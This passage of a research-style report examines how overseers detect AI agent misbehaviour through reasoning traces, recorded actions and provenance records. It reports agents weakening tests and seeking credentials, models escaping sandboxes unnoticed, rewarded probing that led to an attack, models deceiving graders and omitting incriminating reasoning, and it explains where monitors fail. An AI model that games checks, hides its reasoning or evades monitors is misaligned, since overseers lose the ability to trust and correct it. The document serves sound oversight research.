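Investigators can learn more by treating the agent's written reasons as claims to test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, the attack would look more like an accident. In the recreated tests, the model often reasoned the same way, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm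 real people.

These results make an innocent mistake less plausible, but they do not show that the model was scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They knew which excuse to examine only because they had the model's original reasoning.

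Keeping the raw record of every run, rather than only the worst transcript, also lets an operator see how often an agent misbehaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. A one-off slip is unlikely to explain something that happens in about a fifth of runs, though a misunderstanding that the test encourages still could.

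### Monitors with and without the reasoning

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Researchers measure how much written reasoning helps monitors by giving it to some and withholding it from others.

METR's experiment with secret side tasks, described earlier, has the clearest numbers. At the catch and false alarm rates that METR reported for GPT-5, a monitor that read the raw reasoning as well as actions and outputs would flag 16 of the 20 runs with an attempt in the invented example and 49 of the 980 honest ones. A flagged run would then have about a 25% chance of containing an attempt, compared with about 18% if the monitor read only actions and outputs. Both figures are far below the invented check's 63%, mainly because METR's monitors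 raised about five times as many false alarms. METR warns that its thresholds are noisy because, even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the threshold falls.

The runs that METR's monitors missed show where reasoning helps most. As the monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every run in which the side task required a lot of visible activity, but it tended to fail when the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then write only a short answer in a notes file. In another run, OpenAI's o3-pro had to write a particular phrase to a file as its side task. Its main task was to extract a password from another model, so it first tried the phrase as a password and then noted it in the file as a candidate. All the monitors gave this run a low suspicion score, and some classified it as reasonable debugging.

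*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that reading an agent's reasoning helped when the agent openly described its side task there but left no matching evidence in its tool calls. Its main experiments still used monitors that read only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what the agent is doing.

AISI has since measured how well newer models evade a monitor that reads only actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test. Researchers instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected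 escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. This fits METR's finding that monitors perform worst when the harmful part of a run is small. A single short command can look ordinary and may differ from routine work only in the agent's reason for issuing it.

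### When the reasoning is missing or misleading

One objection is that reasoning is useful only if models write down what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made an early and influential case for reading models' reasoning, calling it a "unique safety opportunity" but warning that it might be fragile. That warning now looks justified, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's testing that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

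One such property is a model's need to write its reasoning down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. No earlier model had managed problems longer than about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time without written reasoning. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could not be precise because Astra solved so many of the tasks. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

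A programmer could decide to loosen a test and work out how to do it in well under 15 minutes. An agent with Astra's abilities might therefore take both questionable steps in the running example without writing anything about either.

Models are likely to keep getting better at reasoning silently. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence of this correlation and urges all leading developers to publish figures for their own models.

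Models may also leave things out of the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to do this. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at omitting specified content when told to, although they still struggled to keep omitting it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only under explicit instructions, and its report has no data on how often they omit content in ordinary use.

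OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra includes a similar caveat. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but it bases this largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. Overall, Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI relied on monitoring for key evidence of Astra's good conduct. The objection has some force because the better a model is at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, the less reassuring it is that a monitor finds few of them.

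However, a monitor may still detect misbehavior by a model that can control its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on several tests of control and six tests of monitorability. The relationship between control and monitorability depended on which tests the researchers paired, so a model's control score is a poor guide to whether a monitor will miss something in a particular setting.

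Even when a model has to write down its reasoning to finish a task, it may leave out why it gave its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring the process (the steps that led the model to an answer) from monitoring the influence (why it gave that answer). In a harder version of the running example, the agent might need to write out how to edit a complicated test. Its notes on the code would be accurate and necessary, but they could omit its reason for making the edit.

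Incriminating reasoning should carry more weight than innocent reasoning. If an agent writes that the developer is unlikely to check a test and then weakens the test, that is strong evidence of intent, because an agent acting in good faith would rarely write that. If it writes only that the test seems too strict, an overseer learns less, because an agent acting in bad faith could write the same thing. If it writes nothing, its intent remains unclear. This is a good reason not to rely on reasoning alone, but it is not a reason to delete reasoning that a model has produced.

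### Records too long to read

A raw record can also fail because nobody can read it properly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways for chain-of-thought monitoring to fail: the reasoning omits the relevant information, the reasoning includes it but is hard to understand, or the information is clear and the monitor still makes the wrong prediction. The data-processing inequality concerns only whether information is present, and it assumes a reader who can use everything in the record, which no real reader can do.

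In METR's experiment, some transcripts were too long for the weaker monitors to process. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 23% of runs for this reason, and METR counted each failure as if the monitor had found nothing suspicious. Most of these failures involved transcripts that included the agent's reasoning, so the additional evidence kept that monitor from reading the record. In one long run, GPT-4o failed to notice that the agent had stopped a machine learning task halfway through to solve an unrelated puzzle. In another, it noticed that the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but judged that this could be part of the assigned task.

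A good summary can therefore be more useful to a limited reader than the original, as in the earlier finding that monitors caught more harmful tasks when a model first summarized each step. This is consistent with the inequality, because the summary contains no more information than the record, but the reader uses more of it. A reviewer with ten minutes for a run of several hundred steps would be better off with one page listing every denied request and every edit to a test than with the full trace.

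A reviewer can work from a summary without anyone deleting the full trace, and some of the summary's failures can be found only by checking the trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold, and suggests looking for the earliest broken link when several warning signs appear together. Suppose a monitor misses an agent's attempt to access a credentials file. The agent may have written nothing about the attempt, the summary may have omitted it, or the monitor may have read about it and classified it as harmless. Each problem needs a different fix, and an operator who kept only the summary could not tell whether the summary was at fault.

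### The value of recorded actions

Tool calls and their results are more reliable evidence than reasoning because they do not depend on the agent's candor. An agent can weaken a test without writing down why, but to do so through the harness, it must request the edit. If the harness records every request before executing or rejecting it, a request for a credentials file stays in the record whatever the agent wrote about it. This holds only for actions that pass through the harness. A program that the agent starts may act outside it, so an operator may also need records from the operating system or the network.

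Recorded actions can be ambiguous. AISI's sandbox results show that an automated monitor can have access to every action and still miss an escape. But if the actions are stored, someone can review them later. METR found that more capable monitors were better at catching a given agent, so an operator could rescan old traces as better monitors appear. An investigator with a specific suspicion can also search thousands of runs for one file name, which is much easier than noticing a request for that file as it happens.

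## What happens when training uses the cleaned output

Deleting the refused request from the running example's log leaves the operator knowing less about the model but doesn't change the model, whereas training changes how the model behaves in later runs. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader sees only a cleaned version of an attempt, nothing that the cleanup removed can lower the score.

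A developer can also make the opposite mistake of showing the grader the model's reasoning and penalizing whatever looks suspicious. The model may then learn to leave suspicious things out of its reasoning while still doing them.

### How reward reaches the hidden parts of a run

Suppose a developer trains the agent on the failing-test task, and a cleanup step reduces each run to its last test result before grading. In the running example, that result shows all tests passing, so the grader gives a reward of 1. The training software applies this reward to the model's original output, which makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, including the request for the credentials file and the edit to the test.

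Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the calculation for one common kind of training. The software samples $G$ runs of the same task and compares each run's reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

It then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,t}\mid z_{i,<t},\, q)$$

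where $q$ is the task and $z_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token that the model wrote in run $i$. A single number, $A_i$, multiplies every token in the run. If it is positive, the update pushes all of them up, whether or not they helped.

Here is an invented group of eight runs, graded in two ways. The first grader receives only the test result. The second also receives any edits to the tests and gives no reward for weakening them.

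| Runs | Reward from the result alone | $A_i$ | Reward when the grader sees the edits | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 runs that request the credentials file and weaken the test | 1 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1 run that repairs the code | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +0.875 |
| 5 runs that honestly report failure | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |

The first grader treats cheating and a real repair as equally good. It also makes honest reports of failure less likely.

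Over many runs, training consistently favors weakening the test, because that produces the reward. The refused request for credentials produced nothing, and if such requests never affect the reward, training's upward and downward pushes on how often the agent makes them roughly cancel. But some requests will succeed. If one credentials file in fifty is readable and the password inside leads to a pass, asking for credentials raises the average reward, and training makes these requests more common. Most will still be refused, and a filter that hides refusals from the grader prevents it from penalizing those requests.

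*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case of a model that did the right thing for the wrong reason. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was accurate in every training run, but it was the same whether the agent looked for the coin or just ran to the right.

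### Rewarded probing at OpenAI

No developer appears to have documented computing reward on a sanitized record. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on how its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes training tasks in which the reward did not reflect how the agent had reached its result, but it does not blame sanitization.

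In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, used this to gain access to the original, and copied it exactly into its submission, which earned a positive reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, although the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights and used them to change the time. A grader that checked only the finished post would have found that it met the task's requirements.

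OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the model responsible for most of the attack. Cheating also increased, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, though OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts. Unauthorized messages between agents remained about as common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

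Reward for successful probing is a plausible cause of the increase during training, and OpenAI accepts that it can reinforce the behavior. But the model was also becoming more capable, so the increase does not prove that reward caused it. The true increase may be larger than the measured one, because OpenAI relied on the models' reasoning to find these cases and would have missed probing that a model did not write about.

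The models also tried to deceive automated graders, and OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about doing so in their reasoning. A developer that penalized such reasoning could lose evidence of the deception.

### Penalizing suspicious reasoning

Suppose a grader rewards the output $o$ and subtracts a penalty for reasoning $c$ that a monitor finds suspicious:

$$R = r(o) - \lambda\, m(c)$$

Here $m(c)$ is the monitor's suspicion, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. An agent that writes "a looser test would also pass" and then weakens the test might get 1 for the passing tests and lose 0.8 for the sentence, for a total reward of 0.2. If it makes the same edit without writing the sentence, it gets 1. An honest repair also gets 1, but if the model rarely manages one, most high-scoring runs will be runs where it weakened the test without saying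 so.

This can happen without the model planning any deception, because its runs vary in how much they reveal and training favors those that reveal less.

The main early source for this warning is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They trained a model against a monitor to suppress its misbehavior and found that it could learn to omit incriminating thoughts and still misbehave, which made its reasoning less useful for detecting misbehavior. Yan and Hewitt cite several later studies with similar results, including one by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that found the problem when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. The invented example has the same conflict, because the output reward favors the edit and the penalty applies only to admitting it.

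In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a small model rewarded only for solving equations wrote out all the necessary steps. When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that a monitor would reject, the model learned to write reasoning that the monitor almost always rejected. No developer would want that reward, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to control a monitor's verdict if the reward depends on it.

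### Developers' policies and mistakes

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored about 1.5% of the relevant training runs. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant.

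Redwood, an AI safety organization, mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion, and its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 of every million runs overall, too few to change an average score. But training on that scale might still teach the model to leave out such statements, which are the ones an overseer would most want to see. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

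According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6.

Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. The sampling formula given earlier supports this, since an error with an 8% rate has an over 99.9% chance of appearing in at least one of the 100 samples. The smaller error has at most about a 1% chance. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a stored run and checks whether the reward changes.

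These incidents don't show that Anthropic is careless about safety in general. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. Other developers' practices are harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had said whether it trained against reasoning. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of developers who publish their models' parameters, also found the details of such training unclear.

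### Training on outputs alone

A policy against grading a model's reasoning may not be enough to protect that reasoning. The same model writes the reasoning and the output, so habits it learns in one can carry over to the other. Redwood Research calls this spillover and considers it plausible that spillover matters more than OpenAI's accidental grading.

Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when a developer grades only a model's output and the reward is wrong. They trained pairs of models on three tasks. One model in each pair earned reward for doing what the prompt asked. The other was instead rewarded for exceeding a word limit, preferring answers by Google's Gemini over equally good ones by Claude, or writing code that passed some tests but failed others, depending on the task. On average, the models with the wrong reward did the wrong thing in 87% of runs, compared with 5% for the others.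 When the models with the wrong reward did the wrong thing, a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs.

The models mostly reasoned about the task in the prompt and then produced what the reward favored. In the word-limit task, some models planned to stay within the limit and then wrote three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better when the reasoning contained a draft of the code, because it could check the draft for errors.

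The monitorability scores stayed low as the models learned to misbehave, although the paper's title describes this as degradation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a bad habit without ever writing about it, which is different from revealing a habit and then learning to hide it. The tasks were also fairly simple, and a model doesn't need written reasoning to produce too many words.

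Other results are more encouraging. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on answers that software can check sometimes made reasoning more monitorable, but the gains were negligible on very hard tasks. The small model that learned to solve equations also kept its reasoning clear when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Training on outputs seems least harmful when the reward matches the task and the model benefits from writing its steps down. The running example meets neither condition, because the reward favors a weakened test and the edit requires little thought.

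It is also unclear how much training contributed to the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is "fairly confident" it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Yet Astra became better at controlling its reasoning when told to as reinforcement learning progressed, which earlier models did not. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

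OpenAI found that this control rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability is only part of the explanation, because the decline was much larger than past trends suggested and because OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control. It suggests other possible causes, including a change in the model's architecture and training on text that describes how AI companies monitor reasoning. OpenAI rejects the architectural explanation but is still investigating.

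### Correcting misbehavior without grading the reasoning

Developers can't leave misbehavior uncorrected to keep the reasoning honest, because an agent that weakens tests will weaken customers' tests too. The usual reply to the warning about reasoning is that developers can correct misbehavior by training on the recorded actions. A grader can compare the tests before and after each run and withhold the reward if the agent weakened one, without reading the reasoning.

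Redwood's test gives a useful dividing line: would the reward change if only the reasoning changed?

| Use of the raw record | Can the reasoning change the reward? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a run or raising an alarm | No | Argued to be safe |
| Finding and fixing a flaw in a training task | No | Argued to be safe |
| Penalizing recorded actions | No, if the grader never sees the reasoning | Argued to be safe for the reasoning, apart from spillover |
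| Removing runs from training because a monitor disliked their reasoning | Yes, indirectly | Contested |
| Rewarding reasoning that helps a monitor | Yes | Contested |
| Penalizing suspicious reasoning | Yes | OpenAI's policy is to avoid it |

A developer can use agents' reasoning to discover that they are weakening tests, then write a check that uses only the files and apply it to every run. If the developer instead penalized only the runs whose reasoning mentioned the edit, agents that weakened tests without mentioning it would keep their reward.

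Even the safer uses of monitoring can create some selection pressure. OpenAI now monitors reasoning during training and plans to set thresholds for intervening when it finds misbehavior. A developer that restarted training until its monitor stopped raising alarms would be selecting for models that don't trigger it, though far more weakly than if it graded millions of runs. OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behavior, but has not specified in its report whether they will have access to the reasoning.

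Training on actions has limits too. Redwood Research warns that penalizing the cheating a developer can see may push a model toward cheating that is harder to see. Some misbehavior also leaves no distinctive action to penalize. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which may look the same as an honest failure. The model's reasoning might be the only evidence of intent, so it is important to preserve even though developers may be tempted to use it in training.

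Some researchers want to reward informative reasoning directly. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* made reasoning more useful to monitors on safety tests while also making it shorter. Rewarding length alone brought no improvement on those tests and in one setting produced long, repetitive text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) bases its reward partly on the verdict of a monitor that reads the reasoning. The argument for such methods is that they reward a model more for revealing what it did than for hiding it.

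A model trained with a monitor may learn to satisfy that particular monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* guards against this by testing its models with three other monitors. These tests can show whether the reasoning is informative to new readers, but can't rule out that the model has learned to leave a kind of misbehavior out of its reasoning that none of the tests cover.

Yan and Hewitt offer a less direct method. They had a language model compare stored outputs with their rewards and describe what the reward really favored. They then added this description to half the prompts in a new round of training, so that the model would learn to mention the real goal in its reasoning. The share of bad runs that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also increased. The models still misbehaved in 79% of runs, so a developer would have to use what the monitor found to correct the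 reward.

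## Recording where each part of an output came from

An operator who keeps raw traces for investigators and cleaned versions for users also needs a record of how the raw traces became the cleaned versions. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a stored file that reads "all tests pass" is an agent's complete final message, a summary of a longer report, or what a filter left after removing a sentence about a refused request. *Provenance* is a structured account of what data came from, which process produced it and who was responsible.

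### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the most mature standard vocabulary for recording causal history. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
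- An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
- An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

The term "agent" in PROV is much broader than "AI agent". It covers people, organizations and running software, so the company that deploys a coding agent, the employee who wrote its log filter and the filter itself can all be PROV agents.

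Named relations connect these types, and the running example needs only a few of those relations. In the example, the raw trace is one entity, the cleanup step is an activity, and the message the developer sees is a second entity.

| Statement in PROV's notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `entity(raw)` | There was a raw trace of ten lines |
| `activity(cleanup)` | A cleanup step took place |
| `entity(clean)` | There was a cleaned output, "all tests pass" |
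| `used(cleanup, raw)` | The cleanup step read the raw trace |
| `wasGeneratedBy(clean, cleanup)` | The cleanup step produced the cleaned output |
| `wasDerivedFrom(clean, raw)` | The cleaned output is a transformed version of the raw trace |
| `wasAttributedTo(clean, filter)` | The filter program bears responsibility for the cleaned output |
| `wasAssociatedWith(cleanup, filter, rules7)` | The filter ran the cleanup step, following version 7 of its rules |
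| `actedOnBehalfOf(filter, operator)` | The filter did this for the operator, who keeps some responsibility |

Together these statements form a graph whose links run from each result back to its origins. An overseer who has only the cleaned output can follow these links to learn that a longer version existed, which program shortened it, which rules the program followed and which company to ask for the original. If version 7 of the rules turns out to have deleted too much, the overseer can follow the links the other way to list every output cleaned under that version.

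This graph shows that the cleanup step shortened the trace, but not which lines it left out. A more detailed graph would make each of the ten lines a separate entity. It would show that the cleanup step used all ten lines but that the cleaned output derives only from line 10, so the step read and dropped the other nine. PROV distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint.

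The detailed graph also makes attribution more accurate. The model wrote the request for the credentials file and the harness wrote the refusal, so attributing the whole trace to either would be wrong.

PROV has no test for whether one item was derived from another, so whoever writes the record decides. If the graph has no link between line 3 and the cleaned output, the filter may have dropped the line, or the recording software may have missed the connection.

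### When the cleaned text replaces the raw text

If the harness overwrites the raw trace with the cleaned output, PROV still treats the two versions as separate entities. The harness could record the loss of the raw trace with the statement `wasInvalidatedBy(raw, cleanup)`. *Invalidation* marks the point at which an entity stops being available, for example because something destroyed it. One of W3C's examples is a Picasso painting lost in a plane crash. As with the painting, the record can preserve the date and cause of the trace's loss, but not the trace itself.

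Similarly, an overseer could find out when the cleanup step destroyed the invalidated trace and ask the operator why, but could not read the refused request. This is still much better than ordinary overwriting, which leaves one file with no link to an earlier version, so an overseer would have no reason to suspect that a raw trace had ever existed.

### What a redaction record should contain

A *redaction record* describes one removal in enough detail for someone to assess it later. PROV has no ready-made format for this, but it lets people add their own attributes to any entity or activity. If a filter masked the path in line 3 of the running example, a useful record could look like this:

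| Field | Example entry | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | A file path that may point to credentials | Judge whether the missing text could matter |
| Location | Run 4127, line 3, first argument | See which step the removal affected |
| Rule and version | "Credential paths", version 7 | Check the rule for errors and find other runs it changed |
| Time | Two seconds after the run ended | Distinguish routine cleanup from a change during an investigation |
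| Authority | The operator's security team, acting through the filter | Ask the right people for an explanation |
| Original | A pointer to a restricted copy, and a fingerprint of the full line | Request the original and check that it matches |

In PROV, the rules a filter follows are a *plan*, which is an entity with its own provenance. An overseer could therefore also ask who changed the rules between versions 6 and 7, and when.

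A fingerprint can reveal a short secret. For example, anyone can recover a four-digit code from its hash by hashing all 10,000 possibilities. For short secrets, it is safer to store only a pointer or to restrict access to the fingerprint as tightly as access to the original.

Redaction records in common logging tools contain much less. Splunk's *Redaction processor* documents a component that masks values in logs and can add a note of what it masked. In the sample output in Splunk's tutorial *4.3 Test Redaction Processor*, the note gives the names of the two masked fields, which held a Visa number and a Mastercard number, and a count of 2, but no rule version, authority or fingerprint.

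The sample also shows that a correct redaction record can still mislead. It contains a phone number field that reads "UNKNOWN NUMBER" and an email field that holds what appears to be a hash. Some other step presumably made these changes, because the note's count of 2 does not include them. An American Express number remains in full. A reader would be wrong to take "2" as the total number of alterations, or to take the note as proof that no card numbers were left.

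Splunk warns that a list of redacted fields can leak information in some contexts, which is one reason to keep redaction records short. For instance, a masked field called "HIV test result" reveals that a person took the test. An operator can avoid this leak by showing most readers a plain marker and giving the detailed record only to overseers.

### Extending PROV to AI agents

PROV predates modern AI agents, so it has no specific types for prompts, model calls or tool calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them as special cases of PROV's own types. AI agents become a kind of PROV agent, tool calls and model calls become activities, and prompts and responses become entities. The graph links each tool call to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, response and the model's name and settings.

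To collect this information, a programmer adds a short label to each tool's code, which makes the software record the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves every prompt and response.

Souza and colleagues designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings for the next layer, and an AI agent using GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake could spread through thousands of layers.

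Souza and colleagues demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitates this process. For example, a user could retrieve the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision at layer 2. Another query traced a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to every later result it affected. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that users can answer such questions from the graph, but did not measure how often the answers are complete or how much the recording slows the work.

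In the running example, a graph of this kind would let an overseer trace the weakened test back to the model call that led to the edit, and to its prompt. The prompt would include the refusal and any standing instruction not to touch credentials. But a tool's record begins only when the tool runs. If a filter stopped the request for the credentials file before then, the only record of the request would be in the model's saved response, and an operator who deleted responses to save space would lose that evidence.

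### Relations that compare content

The survey of agent records by Wang and colleagues covers 71 works and defines nine provenance relations. Use, generate and derive come directly from PROV. Trigger, depend-on, update and invalidate are stricter versions of PROV relations. The other two, support and contradict, are new.

PROV has no relations for support or contradiction because it records how things came to exist and does not compare their content. A test result can support an agent's claim even if the agent never read the result. If an agent bases a claim on a document but misstates it, the claim derives from the document even though the document does not support the claim.

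This difference matters for cleaned records. Suppose a summary describes the agent's refused request as "reviewed the project's configuration". A PROV graph would correctly show that the summary derives from the raw trace. To discover that the summary is false, someone has to compare it with the trace, and a "contradict" link records the result.

The relations also differ in how anyone can establish them.

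| Relation | An instance in the running example | How someone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The test run used the edited test file | The harness logs it |
| Trigger | The refusal caused the agent to edit the test | Rerun the agent from line 3 without the refusal |
| Support | The result in line 9 supports the claim that all tests pass | Compare the two texts |
| Contradict | Line 4 conflicts with a summary that reports no denied requests | Compare the two texts |

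Wang and colleagues label each link by its origin. An *instrumented* link comes from the software that ran the agent, an *inferred* link from a later judgment by a person or model, and a *declared* link from the agent itself. Declared links are the weakest evidence. If the agent wrote that it edited the test because the test was too strict, the graph can include that reason only as the agent's own account.

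Recording more detail does not always help. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of logging can show whether one step depended on another, because that requires rerunning the agent with something changed. They advise developers with a limited budget to log each step rather than each token, and to spend the rest on the ability to replay runs and on clear rules for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

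In PROV, "invalidate" means to end an entity's existence, whereas in the survey it means to mark something as no longer reliable while keeping the record of it. An overseer who discovered the weakened test would want the survey's version, because the result "all tests pass" would stay in the graph, with a link from the discovery that undermined it.

Kim and colleagues built LEDGER, a tool that uses relations of this sort. It copies a Codex session's transcript unchanged and extracts individual records with fixed rules. A language model then groups the records and adds links such as "supports" and "checked by". Kim and colleagues warn that these links are interpretations, though the extracted records do not depend on them. In the running example, the model might link the agent's edit to the later test run as "checked by". That link would be true in a sense, but it could reassure a reader who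 did not notice that the edit had changed the test itself.

There is little evidence yet on how well such graphs work. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 sets of benchmarks and found none that tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results to final answers and the repair of mistakes. They also found no agreed measure of whether a trace is complete. Such a measure is hard to devise because nobody can count the events missing from a trace. They think the most practical approach is to run an agent in a test system that records everything, then compare the ordinary trace with the full record. They chose which works to review by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed suitable benchmarks.

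### Missing intent

A provenance graph can describe every step of a run correctly without showing what the agent was trying to do. An honest edit to the test and a deceptive one would produce graphs with the same structure, because the same activities would use and generate the same files. The graph can link to the chain of thought, but an overseer would still have to read that text to look for signs of deception.

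Replaying the run would help only partly. If the agent never edits the test when it can open the credentials file, that is good evidence that the refusal caused the edit. But an honest agent and a deceptive one might both edit the test after a refusal.

### Missing approvals

An overseer often needs to know who allowed an action, and a graph of how data moved may not show this. PROV can represent an approval, and one of W3C's examples includes an approval document that ends an editing activity. However, PROV does not require anyone to record approvals, and a statement that software acted on behalf of a company does not show that anyone there agreed to a particular action. Wang and colleagues considered adding an "authorized by" relation but left the question open because the works they reviewed express permission only indirectly.

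*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how an approval can appear in a log without being valid. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy is stricter and requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and includes a fingerprint of the file. A separate authorization server issues and records the grants, and the firm's mail gateway records each delivery.

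| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a grant | A person approved that grant four seconds before delivery | Matching recipient and file | Met the policy |
| Second | Shows a confirmation in the chat window | No grant | Delivered to an outside address | Broke the policy, if the server's log is complete |
| Third | Names no grant | Lost for that hour | Not needed for the finding | Undecidable |

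For the second email, the agent's log accurately recorded a confirmation click from someone's account. But the confirmation was not tied to a grant for that recipient and file, so it did not count as authorization. Someone reading only the agent's log would probably have concluded that a person approved the email. Even for the first email, the logs cannot show whether the person understood what they were approving.

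A harness may also approve some tool calls automatically, such as those that match a list of permitted commands. Its log should distinguish these from calls that a person approved, because "approved" could otherwise mean either.

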